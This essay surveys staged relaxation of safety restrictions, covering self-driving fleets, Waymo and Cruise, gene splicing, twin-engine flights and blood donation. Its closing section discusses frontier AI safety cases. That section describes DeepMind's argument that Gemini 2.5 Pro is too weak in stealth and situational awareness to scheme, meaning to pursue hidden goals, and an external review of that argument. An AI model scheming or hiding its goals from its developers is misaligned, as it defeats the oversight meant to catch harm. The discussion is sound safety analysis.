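In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) offer a way to calculate how large the next stage may be. They calculate how much further a fleet can operate before the chance of even one accident caused by its self-driving system exceeds an agreed limit, such as 5%, and call that amount of operation the confidence horizon. They do not try to show that the accident rate is below some tiny figure, which could take the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

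The calculation starts with the assessor's prior confidence, say 92%, that the system has no dangerous fault. Like the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, it then assumes that any fault is of the worst kind, rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause an accident soon.

In a hypothetical group of 100 fleets, 92 have no fault and 8 have the worst one. Each fleet operates for 120 vehicle-months. A faulty fleet has about a 69% chance of having no accident in that time, so on average 5.5 of the 8 still look safe, along with the other 92. If these 97.5 fleets each operate for another 600 vehicle-months, about 4.7 of them, or just under 5%, have an accident. An accident-free record of 120 vehicle-months therefore supports a further stage five times as long.

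In general, let θ be the prior confidence, *k* the length of the next stage as a multiple of the record, and *x* the chance that a faulty fleet would have got through the record so far. The chance of no accident in the next stage is then:

(θ + (1 − θ)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)*x*)

The method uses whichever value of *x* makes this smallest. Bishop and colleagues report the prior confidence that each length of stage requires:

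| Next stage compared with the record so far | Prior confidence needed to keep the chance of an accident under 5% | To keep it under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |

An assessor with an open mind can justify going only slightly beyond the existing record at each stage. Someone who wants to go 100 times further than the record must already be about 95% sure that there is no fault, so the record adds almost nothing to the case for doing so.

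A growing fleet uses up its horizon in fewer calendar months. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five self-driving vehicles in a restricted setting, such as a mine, for 24 months. That makes 120 vehicle-months, and with a prior of 92% the horizon is another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use it up. But the company now begins adding ten vehicles a month, so 15 operate in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth. The fleet therefore reaches 600 vehicle-months in ten months.

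If nothing goes wrong in those months, they also add to the record, and the horizon keeps moving ahead. If production stays steady, the horizon approaches about 1.45 times the period since production began. A sudden increase in production temporarily shortens it again. The company can make the first drop smaller by adding three vehicles a month for a year and then ten a month, which keeps the horizon from ever falling below 15.4 months. A regulator who required a horizon of at least a year at all times would reject the first plan and accept the second.

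The 5% limit applies to each stage separately. With a prior of 92%, the chance that a fault ever causes an accident is at most 8%. But an assessor who starts with a prior of 50% and takes many short steps could stay within the limit at every stage and still face as much as a 50% chance of an eventual accident. The calculation also cannot justify the first stage, because five times a record of zero is zero.

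Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that few people could justify strong confidence that a car on public roads has no dangerous fault. For early road tests, they rely instead on confidence that the car's accident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres. An assessor who is 80% confident of this and accepts a 10% chance of an accident can, at each step, allow three times the distance already driven. For example, after one car has driven for a month, three cars may drive for the next month. This approximation holds up to about 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, which Waymo's cars now cover in about a day.

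In this model, a single accident also removes all of the assessor's confidence, because that confidence depended on the system never failing. That is reasonable for a few vehicles in a mine. A large taxi fleet will have some accidents however safe it is, and Bishop and colleagues say they still have to extend the method to such cases. Here too, frequent software updates make the past record weaker evidence.

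### Koopman's objection and alternative

The engineer Philip Koopman thinks this approach exposes the public to undue risk. In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he criticised the use of accident-free testing to justify more testing, the phased release of software updates, and arguments that a system is probably perfect. The outline, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that testing cars with no driver on board is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

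The example of 100 fleets shows why the objection has force. Of the eight faulty fleets, two or three have an accident during the pilot, before the calculation has been used to permit anything, and the people they hit never agreed to take part. Strigini (2023) suggests that people can accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain, and that nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". Anyone who approves a new system takes this kind of gamble, whether or not they calculate the odds, so the unease does not refute the method. But it is fair to ask where the 92% came from, because the arithmetic that follows is worth very little if the figure came from a good feeling about the company.

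Koopman would base each step on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) want developers to do as much testing as is practical, follow established engineering standards, maintain a strong safety culture and keep learning from the cars on the road. They concede that this leaves much uncertainty at release. If 100 kinds of event each occur on average once in 100 million miles, a company with 100 million miles of road data will have missed about 37 of them, and its cars will meet one of those 37 about every 2.7 million miles.

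Koopman and Wagner therefore accept less confidence at release in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards. The company ties measurements to particular claims in its safety case and responds to every incident, including near misses. If one claim is that the cars give way to people at crossings, each failure to do so counts against it, even if the pedestrian jumps clear. Tracking such leading indicators (frequent events that tend to precede a rare harm) reveals a problem sooner than counting deaths.

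Both sides allow cars on the road before anyone has proved them safe, but they differ over what should permit the next step. Koopman's condition seems better, because a fleet can avoid accidents by luck but is less likely to avoid near misses that way. The confidence horizon is still useful as a cap, since a persuasive safety case doesn't justify letting a fleet grow fiftyfold in a month.

Both approaches depend on what the company records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason, but some records show only that it failed.

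The missing detail about the kind of mistake makes no difference until something goes wrong, but then it can matter enormously. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of mistake it was concludes that roughly ten billion more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence, while an equally cautious assessor who does know may need about ten trillion.

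The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so a monitor that does make it is probably not good. An assessor who lumps all failures together misses this evidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend working out the confidence for every combination of failures that fits the record and using the lowest. Their study covers records that lack detail but not inaccurate ones, which can mislead even when they show no failures, as happens when drug side effects are under-reported.

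### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By March 2026 they had covered 220.6 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human benchmark. By June 2026 Waymo reported 271.3 million miles and 95% fewer such crashes. More than half of those miles were driven after September 2025.

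As Kalra and Paddock's figures showed, injuries provide clear evidence long before deaths do. In Waymo's case they are about 300 times as common. Suppose the cars have 80% fewer crashes of some kind than people. The difference becomes clear at 95% confidence roughly when human drivers would have had five, since the cars would typically have had one. The table applies this to Waymo's benchmarks and, for deaths, to the national rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. (That rate includes all kinds of road, so the last row is only a rough guide.)

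| Outcome | Expected for human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Miles in which human drivers would have about five |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,023 | 1.3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 57 | 24 million |
| Death | 3 | 417 million |

Waymo says it does not yet report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It sensibly counts them with serious injuries. If it left deaths out, a technology that killed people who would otherwise have been seriously injured would look safer than it was.

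The same problem affects single cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Cars no safer than human drivers would also have no such crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. A regulator in Atlanta could rely on the local figures for airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind, which are statistically significant, but would have to use evidence from other cities for serious injuries.

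Waymo produced all these figures itself. It takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require it to file, publishes the data and uses methods that its researchers have described in peer-reviewed journals. It also chose the benchmark, and it pools the miles of every software version because each version alone has too few for a clear result. The total is therefore little help in judging whether last month's update was an improvement. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

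The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Human and driverless crash rates are hard to compare because people leave many crashes unreported, while driverless car companies have had to report even scrapes. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human count of injury crashes. The IIHS researchers instead removed the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, which left 22% of the 736 they examined. The two corrections give almost the same figure for injuries, 81% and 82%, which is good evidence that the benchmark does not explain the gap.

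The IIHS results varied more by city than the headline figure implies. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though over a small number of miles. The researchers also had to use Waymo's own mileage, because companies are not required to report how far their cars drive. IIHS concluded that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. This is a serious gap for a staged plan, and regulators could close much of it by making monthly mileage reports a condition of the permit.

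### How California stopped Cruise

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of firefighters. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed.

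On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play it but had not pointed out the dragging.

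Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behaved after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a risk of serious injury similar to October's might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At the estimated rate, the chance of such a crash over that distance was only 5% to 39%, so the clean record before October could not have ruled out the fault.

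People outside Cruise also cannot easily tell whether its cars were worse than Waymo's overall. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report, but it had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

The suspension worked well in some respects. The department could act at once, it could act over missing information as well as injuries, and it left Waymo's permits in place because the evidence concerned Cruise. The earlier expansion is harder to defend. The commission let both companies operate throughout the city around the clock, although conflicts with firefighters were already a visible warning. It could have allowed more cars or more hours only as the number of those conflicts fell. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

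### Faults in staged plans

A company or regulator that chooses the test after seeing the results can make almost any stage look like a success. If driverless cars are no safer than human drivers and someone checks ten unrelated outcomes at 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly show an improvement. Ending the stage on the day the figures look best has a similar effect. Waymo (2025) changed its public safety page in June 2025 to focus on the most serious outcomes. This is reasonable, since those crashes matter most, and the company still publishes the others for download and says it publishes its benchmarks and intended analyses in advance. A regulator should still fix the outcomes in the permit, so that nobody has to judge the motives for a later change.

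Stages can also be too short to reveal a delayed harm. Suppose a product causes an illness that takes ten years to appear, and a regulator allows 1,000 users in the first year, 10,000 more in the second and 100,000 more in the third. No cases will appear during any of the three stages, and 111,000 people will have used the product before the first case can occur. Unless the illness has an early sign, the regulator needs to limit the number of users for the full ten years. Driverless taxis are an easy case in this respect, because a crash is visible immediately.

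Some plans end the restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. A regulator who is short of staff then lifts the restriction by doing nothing, as could happen under the American drug law of 1938. A safer plan keeps the company at its current stage if the regulator misses a review, with the permission it has already earned but no more. Because the delay then hurts the company, the plan should also require the regulator to give a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date.

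The worst fault in a staged plan is having no practical way to reverse a step. A company can order its taxis off the road within hours, but OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had copied it, so its staged release could control only later releases. Even a reversible step becomes harder to undo as people come to depend on it. A city that cuts its night buses because driverless taxis are cheap will hesitate to suspend the taxis after a crash. Before each expansion, the regulator should ask who would be stranded by a suspension and how long a full withdrawal would take. It can check the second answer by having the company take all its taxis off the road for an hour.

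## Three restrictions that were relaxed when harm did not appear

Step by step, American authorities have relaxed restrictions on gene splicing, on twin-engine airliners flying over oceans, and on blood donation by gay and bisexual men. Nobody had a complete plan at the start in any of the three cases. The feared disasters did not follow, but the mere absence of harm was only a small part of the case for relaxing each restriction.

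### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on such hazards, in 1973, to the plans of Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz.

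In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes one as creating self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group had no evidence that either was dangerous. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists appear to have kept to it.

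About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these principles in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and they banned six kinds of experiment. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

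Scientists who wanted less containment bore the burden of proof. From December 1978, NIH could exempt a class of experiments if it found no "significant risk to health or the environment", a much lower standard than proof of no risk.

Supporters of looser rules could point out that by 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA, and nobody was known to have fallen ill. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a risk of up to 1.2% per investigation, which would be intolerable if the harm were an epidemic. The containment used in the work might also have prevented harm, and a cancer could have taken decades to appear.

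Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH produced much better evidence by trying to cause the harm. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that a tiny injected dose is enough. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, fed or injected the live bacteria into mice, checked the mice for signs of infection, and found none. When the team cut the viral DNA back out and injected it on its own, it did infect mice. This second result matters as much as the first because it showed that the DNA still worked and that the test could detect an infection. The chance of seeing no harm if the danger were real, *s*, was therefore small for this experiment, whereas it was close to 100% for the 250 investigations.

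Not every result was reassuring. The team also put polyoma DNA into a virus that attacks bacteria. When the viral DNA carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, it infected some of the mice injected with it, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that people were overlooking such positive results and that other hazards remained untested. For example, gut bacteria might make a hormone or a toxin from an inserted gene, which a test for viral infection would not detect.

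Specialists in gut infections supplied a third kind of evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, had lost so many of the traits a germ needs to spread that inserting DNA was unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Some participants protested when others presented this as a general finding of safety, because K-12 might still pass its DNA to hardier bacteria.

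NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, exempting about a third of experiments, and then revised them roughly every three months. In January 1980 it moved most work with *E. coli* K-12 to ordinary laboratories, and in 1981 it exempted nearly all of that work. In 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review but rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. That year the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria. No known epidemic has come from recombinant *E. coli*.

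Critics said commercial pressure had loosened the controls before the evidence justified it. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, less than four months after the moratorium letter, and Genentech, the first company founded to commercialize the method, opened in 1976. Yi describes how the cloning work behind that patent increased the tension between safety and commerce. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that lobbying by scientists and fear of foreign competition did more than new evidence to dismantle the controls. The dates give this some support. Rowe and Martin's team published its main results in March 1979, three months after the first large relaxation, so outside critics had little chance to examine them beforehand.

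The critics were probably right about the timetable, but the conclusion about K-12 has held up. It only ever applied to one feeble strain, though, and twenty-five years of safe work with that strain gave no indication of what would happen with mousepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single mouse gene to mousepox and that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

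### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

An airliner that loses one of its two engines in mid-ocean has to reach land on the other. From 1953, American rules therefore required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed otherwise. The rule dated from the time of piston engines, which failed much more often than jets. Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA in the early 1980s, reportedly told Boeing that he was firmly against letting twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water.

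The FAA relaxed the limit in steps, which it describes in its final rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in June 1985 and 180 minutes in December 1988. In March 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific for flights that could not stay within 180 minutes because of bad weather or airport conditions. The 2007 rule opened most of the remaining routes. Manufacturers had to prove that the aircraft and its engines were reliable enough, and each airline to prove that it could maintain and operate them.

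Nobody could have proved this by counting crashes, so the FAA counted engine shutdowns in flight, which are a leading indicator because a twin has to lose one engine before it can lose both. From 1988 the FAA expected no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. The 2007 rule requires 0.01 for general approval beyond 180 minutes. (In 1985 the FAA had set no rate at all, and simply required manufacturers to fix every known cause of shutdowns.)

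These rates give the chance of losing both engines, provided that the engines fail independently. Take an eight-hour flight at the 180-minute standard. Two engines run for 16 engine-hours between them, so one of them shuts down on about one flight in 3,100. The other must then run for up to three hours, and its chance of failing in that time is about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one in 52 million flights. For a shutdown rate *λ* per engine-hour, a flight of *T* hours and a diversion of *D* hours, the chance is approximately:

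2*λ*²*TD*

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines independently on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million |

The calculated risk falls as the permitted distance grows, because the calculation squares the shutdown rate but not the distance. These risk figures are somewhat too high, since an aircraft spends most of its flight closer to an airport than the limit allows. The FAA used the same reasoning in its proposal for the rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). It multiplied the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the shutdown rate, and concluded that halving the rate would allow diversions four times as long at the same risk.

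The shutdown rate is also quick to measure. The FAA normally wanted about 250,000 engine-hours of service before approving an aircraft and its engines, which 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate in about four months. Over those hours, engines at the 0.02 standard would average five shutdowns. Engines at 0.05 would average 12 or 13, and would have five or fewer only 1.5% of the time. Confirming directly that double failures happen on fewer than one flight in 52 million would take about 156 million flights without one. At 1,000 extended flights a day, roughly the world total in 2004, that would take more than 400 years.

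All of this assumes that engines fail independently, which can be badly wrong. On the same assumption, the FAA calculated that a three-engine airliner would be as safe as a twin-engine one even if its engines shut down 20 times as often. Yet in 1983 an Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each. In 1989, volcanic ash over Alaska damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. When one engine of a twin stops, the other also has to work harder and may fail if it is worn.

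Suppose 1% of shutdowns have a cause that also stops the other engine. At a shutdown rate of 0.01, Defense Daily calculates one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights, so both engines would stop on about one flight in 620,000. This is about 250 times the risk in the last row of the table, which assumes the engines fail independently. Halving the shutdown rate would then only halve the risk, and a third engine might not help at all.

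Running out of fuel stops every engine, however reliable. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 glided to a landing at Gimli, Manitoba, after ground staff loaded too little fuel, and in August 2001 an Air Transat A330 with a fuel leak glided to the Azores. The FAA treated both flights as near misses and wrote that the crews had been extremely lucky. The 2007 rule requires newly designed aircraft to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert. Airlines must also avoid having one person work on both engines during the same maintenance visit, so that a single mistake cannot disable both.

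The FAA keeps checking the engine shutdown rate after approval, using a 12-month average. If the rate is too high, the FAA can shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or withdraw approval, but it first looks for a shared cause, because a small fleet can exceed the limit through bad luck. A single shutdown in a fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day raises the yearly rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, which is above the strictest limit.

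Extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. Some of these airliners are now allowed to fly more than five hours from an airport. Independent failures of both engines have not caused a crash on these flights, but a single fault that disables both engines remains a danger. In January 2008, ice in the fuel system starved both engines of a Boeing 777 on its approach to Heathrow. The plane came down just short of the runway and everyone survived, but the same fault over an ocean might have killed them all.

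While the FAA was loosening the rules for twin-engine aircraft, it tightened them for aircraft with three or four engines. Their operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed new rules to be unnecessary. The FAA answered that the record came from different conditions, because airlines were now flying more remote routes and some of the airports they might divert to had closed. The record was therefore weak evidence about the safety of these newer flights. The FAA cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12½ hours after take-off, the aircraft would have to descend to protect its passengers, would burn more fuel at the lower altitude, and could reach neither its destination nor its starting point.

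### Blood donation by gay and bisexual men

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, entered the American blood supply before anyone had identified it, and thousands of patients caught it from transfusions and clotting products. In September 1985 the FDA advised blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. Infection was much more common among these men, and the first HIV tests, approved that year, could miss an infection for weeks.

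The FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023) gives the later steps and the evidence for each. In practice, people who wanted to relax the ban had to show that doing so would not make patients less safe.

In December 2015 the FDA replaced its lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men with a wait of 12 months after they last had sex with another man. It relied on new American studies of donors and on Australia, which had made the same change without a visible loss of safety. In April 2020 it cut the wait to three months, citing two years of American monitoring and the experience of Britain and Canada. Blood was also short because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2023 it dropped the separate rule for these men. Blood banks now ask every donor about new or multiple partners in the past three months, and turn away those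 who had either and also had anal sex in that time.

The last change also added a restriction. Drugs that prevent HIV can delay its detection, so donors must now wait three months after taking them as pills and two years after an injection. Without this rule, tests might have missed a growing number of infections, and a clean record would have become weaker evidence of safety.

The first evaluation, *HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors and transfusion risk* (2020), compared the 15 months before the 2015 change with the two years after it. ContagionLive's *Has the Incidence of HIV Changed With New FDA Rules* reports that after the change, first-time donors had 2.85 new HIV infections per 100,000 person-years, which was not significantly different from the earlier rate.

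*Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the wait was shortened in 2020, new HIV infections among donors fell from 2.22 to 1.03 per 100,000 person-years. The estimated risk that tests would miss an infected donation fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million. The shorter wait is very unlikely to have caused these declines. Infections may have become rarer in the population, or the pandemic may have changed who gave blood. Still, the figures make it implausible that the new rule greatly increased the risk.

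The evidence since 2023 is more mixed. *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025), from AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists, covers about 18 million donations, half from the 15 months before individual assessment and half from the 15 months after. The share with HIV was stable overall but rose slightly among donors aged 25 to 54 and among Hispanic donors. Syphilis rose from 35 to 45 per 100,000 donations, in line with a national increase.

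Counting infected patients would have shown very little about whether the change increased the risk. At a rate of 0.23 per million, about two of the nine million donations after the change would be infectious but missed by the tests. If the risk had doubled, the expected number would be about four, but there would still be a one-in-five chance of seeing two or fewer. Researchers therefore study the infected donations that the tests catch, which are much more common and never reach a patient.

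They can also test a specific fear, that looser rules would attract people who had just taken a risk and wanted a free HIV test. Any infection they had would often be too recent for the tests to detect. If more of these donors were coming, the average infected donor would have had HIV for a shorter time. AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) reports that the average time since infection has instead grown among first-time donors, which is good evidence against that fear.

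However, the newest analysis, which the testing organisation CTS (2026) summarised in July, raises concern about rising rates of new HIV and hepatitis B infections among first-time donors and overall. Rates among repeat donors were stable. The concern rests on a small number of donors who tested positive for the virus's genes before they had developed antibodies. These donors come closest to passing undetected, so they are the right ones to watch, but a few extra cases could easily be chance. The FDA should decide before the next figures arrive how large a rise, over how many donations, would justify stricter questions.

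There is a similar warning sign in England, where the number of gay and bisexual donors with syphilis rose from 68 in the three and a half years before individual assessment began in 2021 to 170 in the same length of time afterwards (*Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England*). The later cases show that some donors who pass the new questions have recently been exposed to a sexually transmitted infection. The increase is not evidence that the questions work badly, because more gay and bisexual men could give blood after the change and syphilis also became more common among other male donors.

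The American ban was reasonable in 1985, when the tests were poor and the danger of restricting too little was plain, but it may have lasted too long. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* attributes thousands of preventable infections worldwide to delays in protecting the blood supply. But blood banks began testing for the virus's genes in 1999, and an infection can now escape detection for ten days at most, according to Carter BloodCare, a Texas blood bank. In 2005, a man who had last had sex with another man in 1978 was well past that window but still could not give blood, while a woman who had slept with a man she knew had HIV had to wait only a year.

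Defenders of the ban had some better arguments. A blood bank might test an infected donation and still release it by mistake, and this could happen more often if it collected more infected donations. Another unknown virus might also spread first among the same men. The government sensibly studied release errors before it changed the rule, but it began only after 2010. *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion* notes that Australia had moved to a 12-month wait in 2000 and later found no added risk. The United States waited five more years after that finding was published in 2010. The ban therefore lasted at least five years too long, and probably more than ten, since better tests had removed most of the reason for it before Australia's results were published.

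Like any outright ban, this one could not produce evidence on whether lifting it would be safe. That evidence had to come from other countries or from studies of the excluded men that did not use their blood, and for years no American agency had a strong reason to seek evidence from either source.

### Why these cases were easier than most

The three authorities had different advantages, and none had all of them in full.

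| | Measurable precursor | Safe experiment | Reversible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None that NIH tracked routinely | Polyoma DNA in mice, inside a sealed laboratory | NIH could restore containment but could not recall an escaped organism |
| Twin-engine airliners | Engine shutdowns | Ground tests and test flights on one engine | The FAA can withdraw approval at once |
| Blood donation | Infected donations that the tests catch | Studies of would-be donors whose blood no patient receives | The FDA can restore a longer wait, though it cannot cure a patient already infected |

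One strong advantage can make up for the lack of another. NIH had no precursor to count, but it could test something close to the worst case on mice. The FAA could count dozens of failures of a single engine, even though it could not safely stage a double engine failure over an ocean.

British officials had almost none of these advantages when they judged the risk of BSE to people in 1990. The risk from mirror bacteria is even harder to judge. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating these bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses and might therefore escape immune defences. Rowe and Martin could test a dangerous virus's DNA in a weak host, but a complete test of mirror bacteria would require creating them. Researchers can still test some steps in the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins,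 without building a living cell.

The three cases are also a biased sample, because this section includes them partly because they ended well. If governments relaxed 100 restrictions on evidence of similar quality and 20 of those decisions led to disaster, one could still pick three successes from the other 80, so three successes don't show how often such decisions fail.

Offshore oil drilling is an example from the other group. On 31 March 2010 President Barack Obama announced plans to open more of the American coast to drilling, and two days later he defended them by saying that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The rig was not drilling under the new plans, but the accident undermined the argument for them, and the government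 withdrew most of the expansion that December. Crews regularly lost control of wells for short periods without a major spill. These incidents were a measurable precursor to one, but Obama cited the lack of spills instead.

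## Who must prove what for frontier AI in 2026

A company that wants to release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, rarely has a numerical target to meet, such as the engine shutdown rate that airlines had to reach before flying twin-engine aircraft farther from land. In December 2026, release depends on the company's own safety policy, on state and European laws that mostly ask for information, and on an American federal review whose terms the government had not published as of October 2026. These arrangements differ in who bears the burden of proof, what standard applies, what evidence counts and what would end a restriction.

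### Safety cases that expire

AI companies have begun to defend their models with safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Koopman wants for driverless cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim might be that a model cannot help anyone break into a bank. The evidence might be that the model failed in tests, and the argument would explain why a model that fails those tests would also fail against a real bank. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case largely holds until someone changes the design. But AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a business that builds on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed.

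The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do the harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to act on them. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both.

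As with aircraft engines, the strength of this argument depends on whether the two abilities are independent. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has the stealth ability and a 20% chance that it has the awareness ability. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has both is 2%. If every model with the stealth ability also has the awareness ability, the chance is 10%. This overlap is plausible because more capable models tend to be better at most things.

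*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case but could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

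They also challenged the premise about stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden anything in either case. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a scheming model could do as much on purpose, but they undermine DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

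Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use, which is what someone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know.

Even a sound argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous will stop holding as models improve. Developers are working to add the abilities whose absence keeps the model safe, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make it more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

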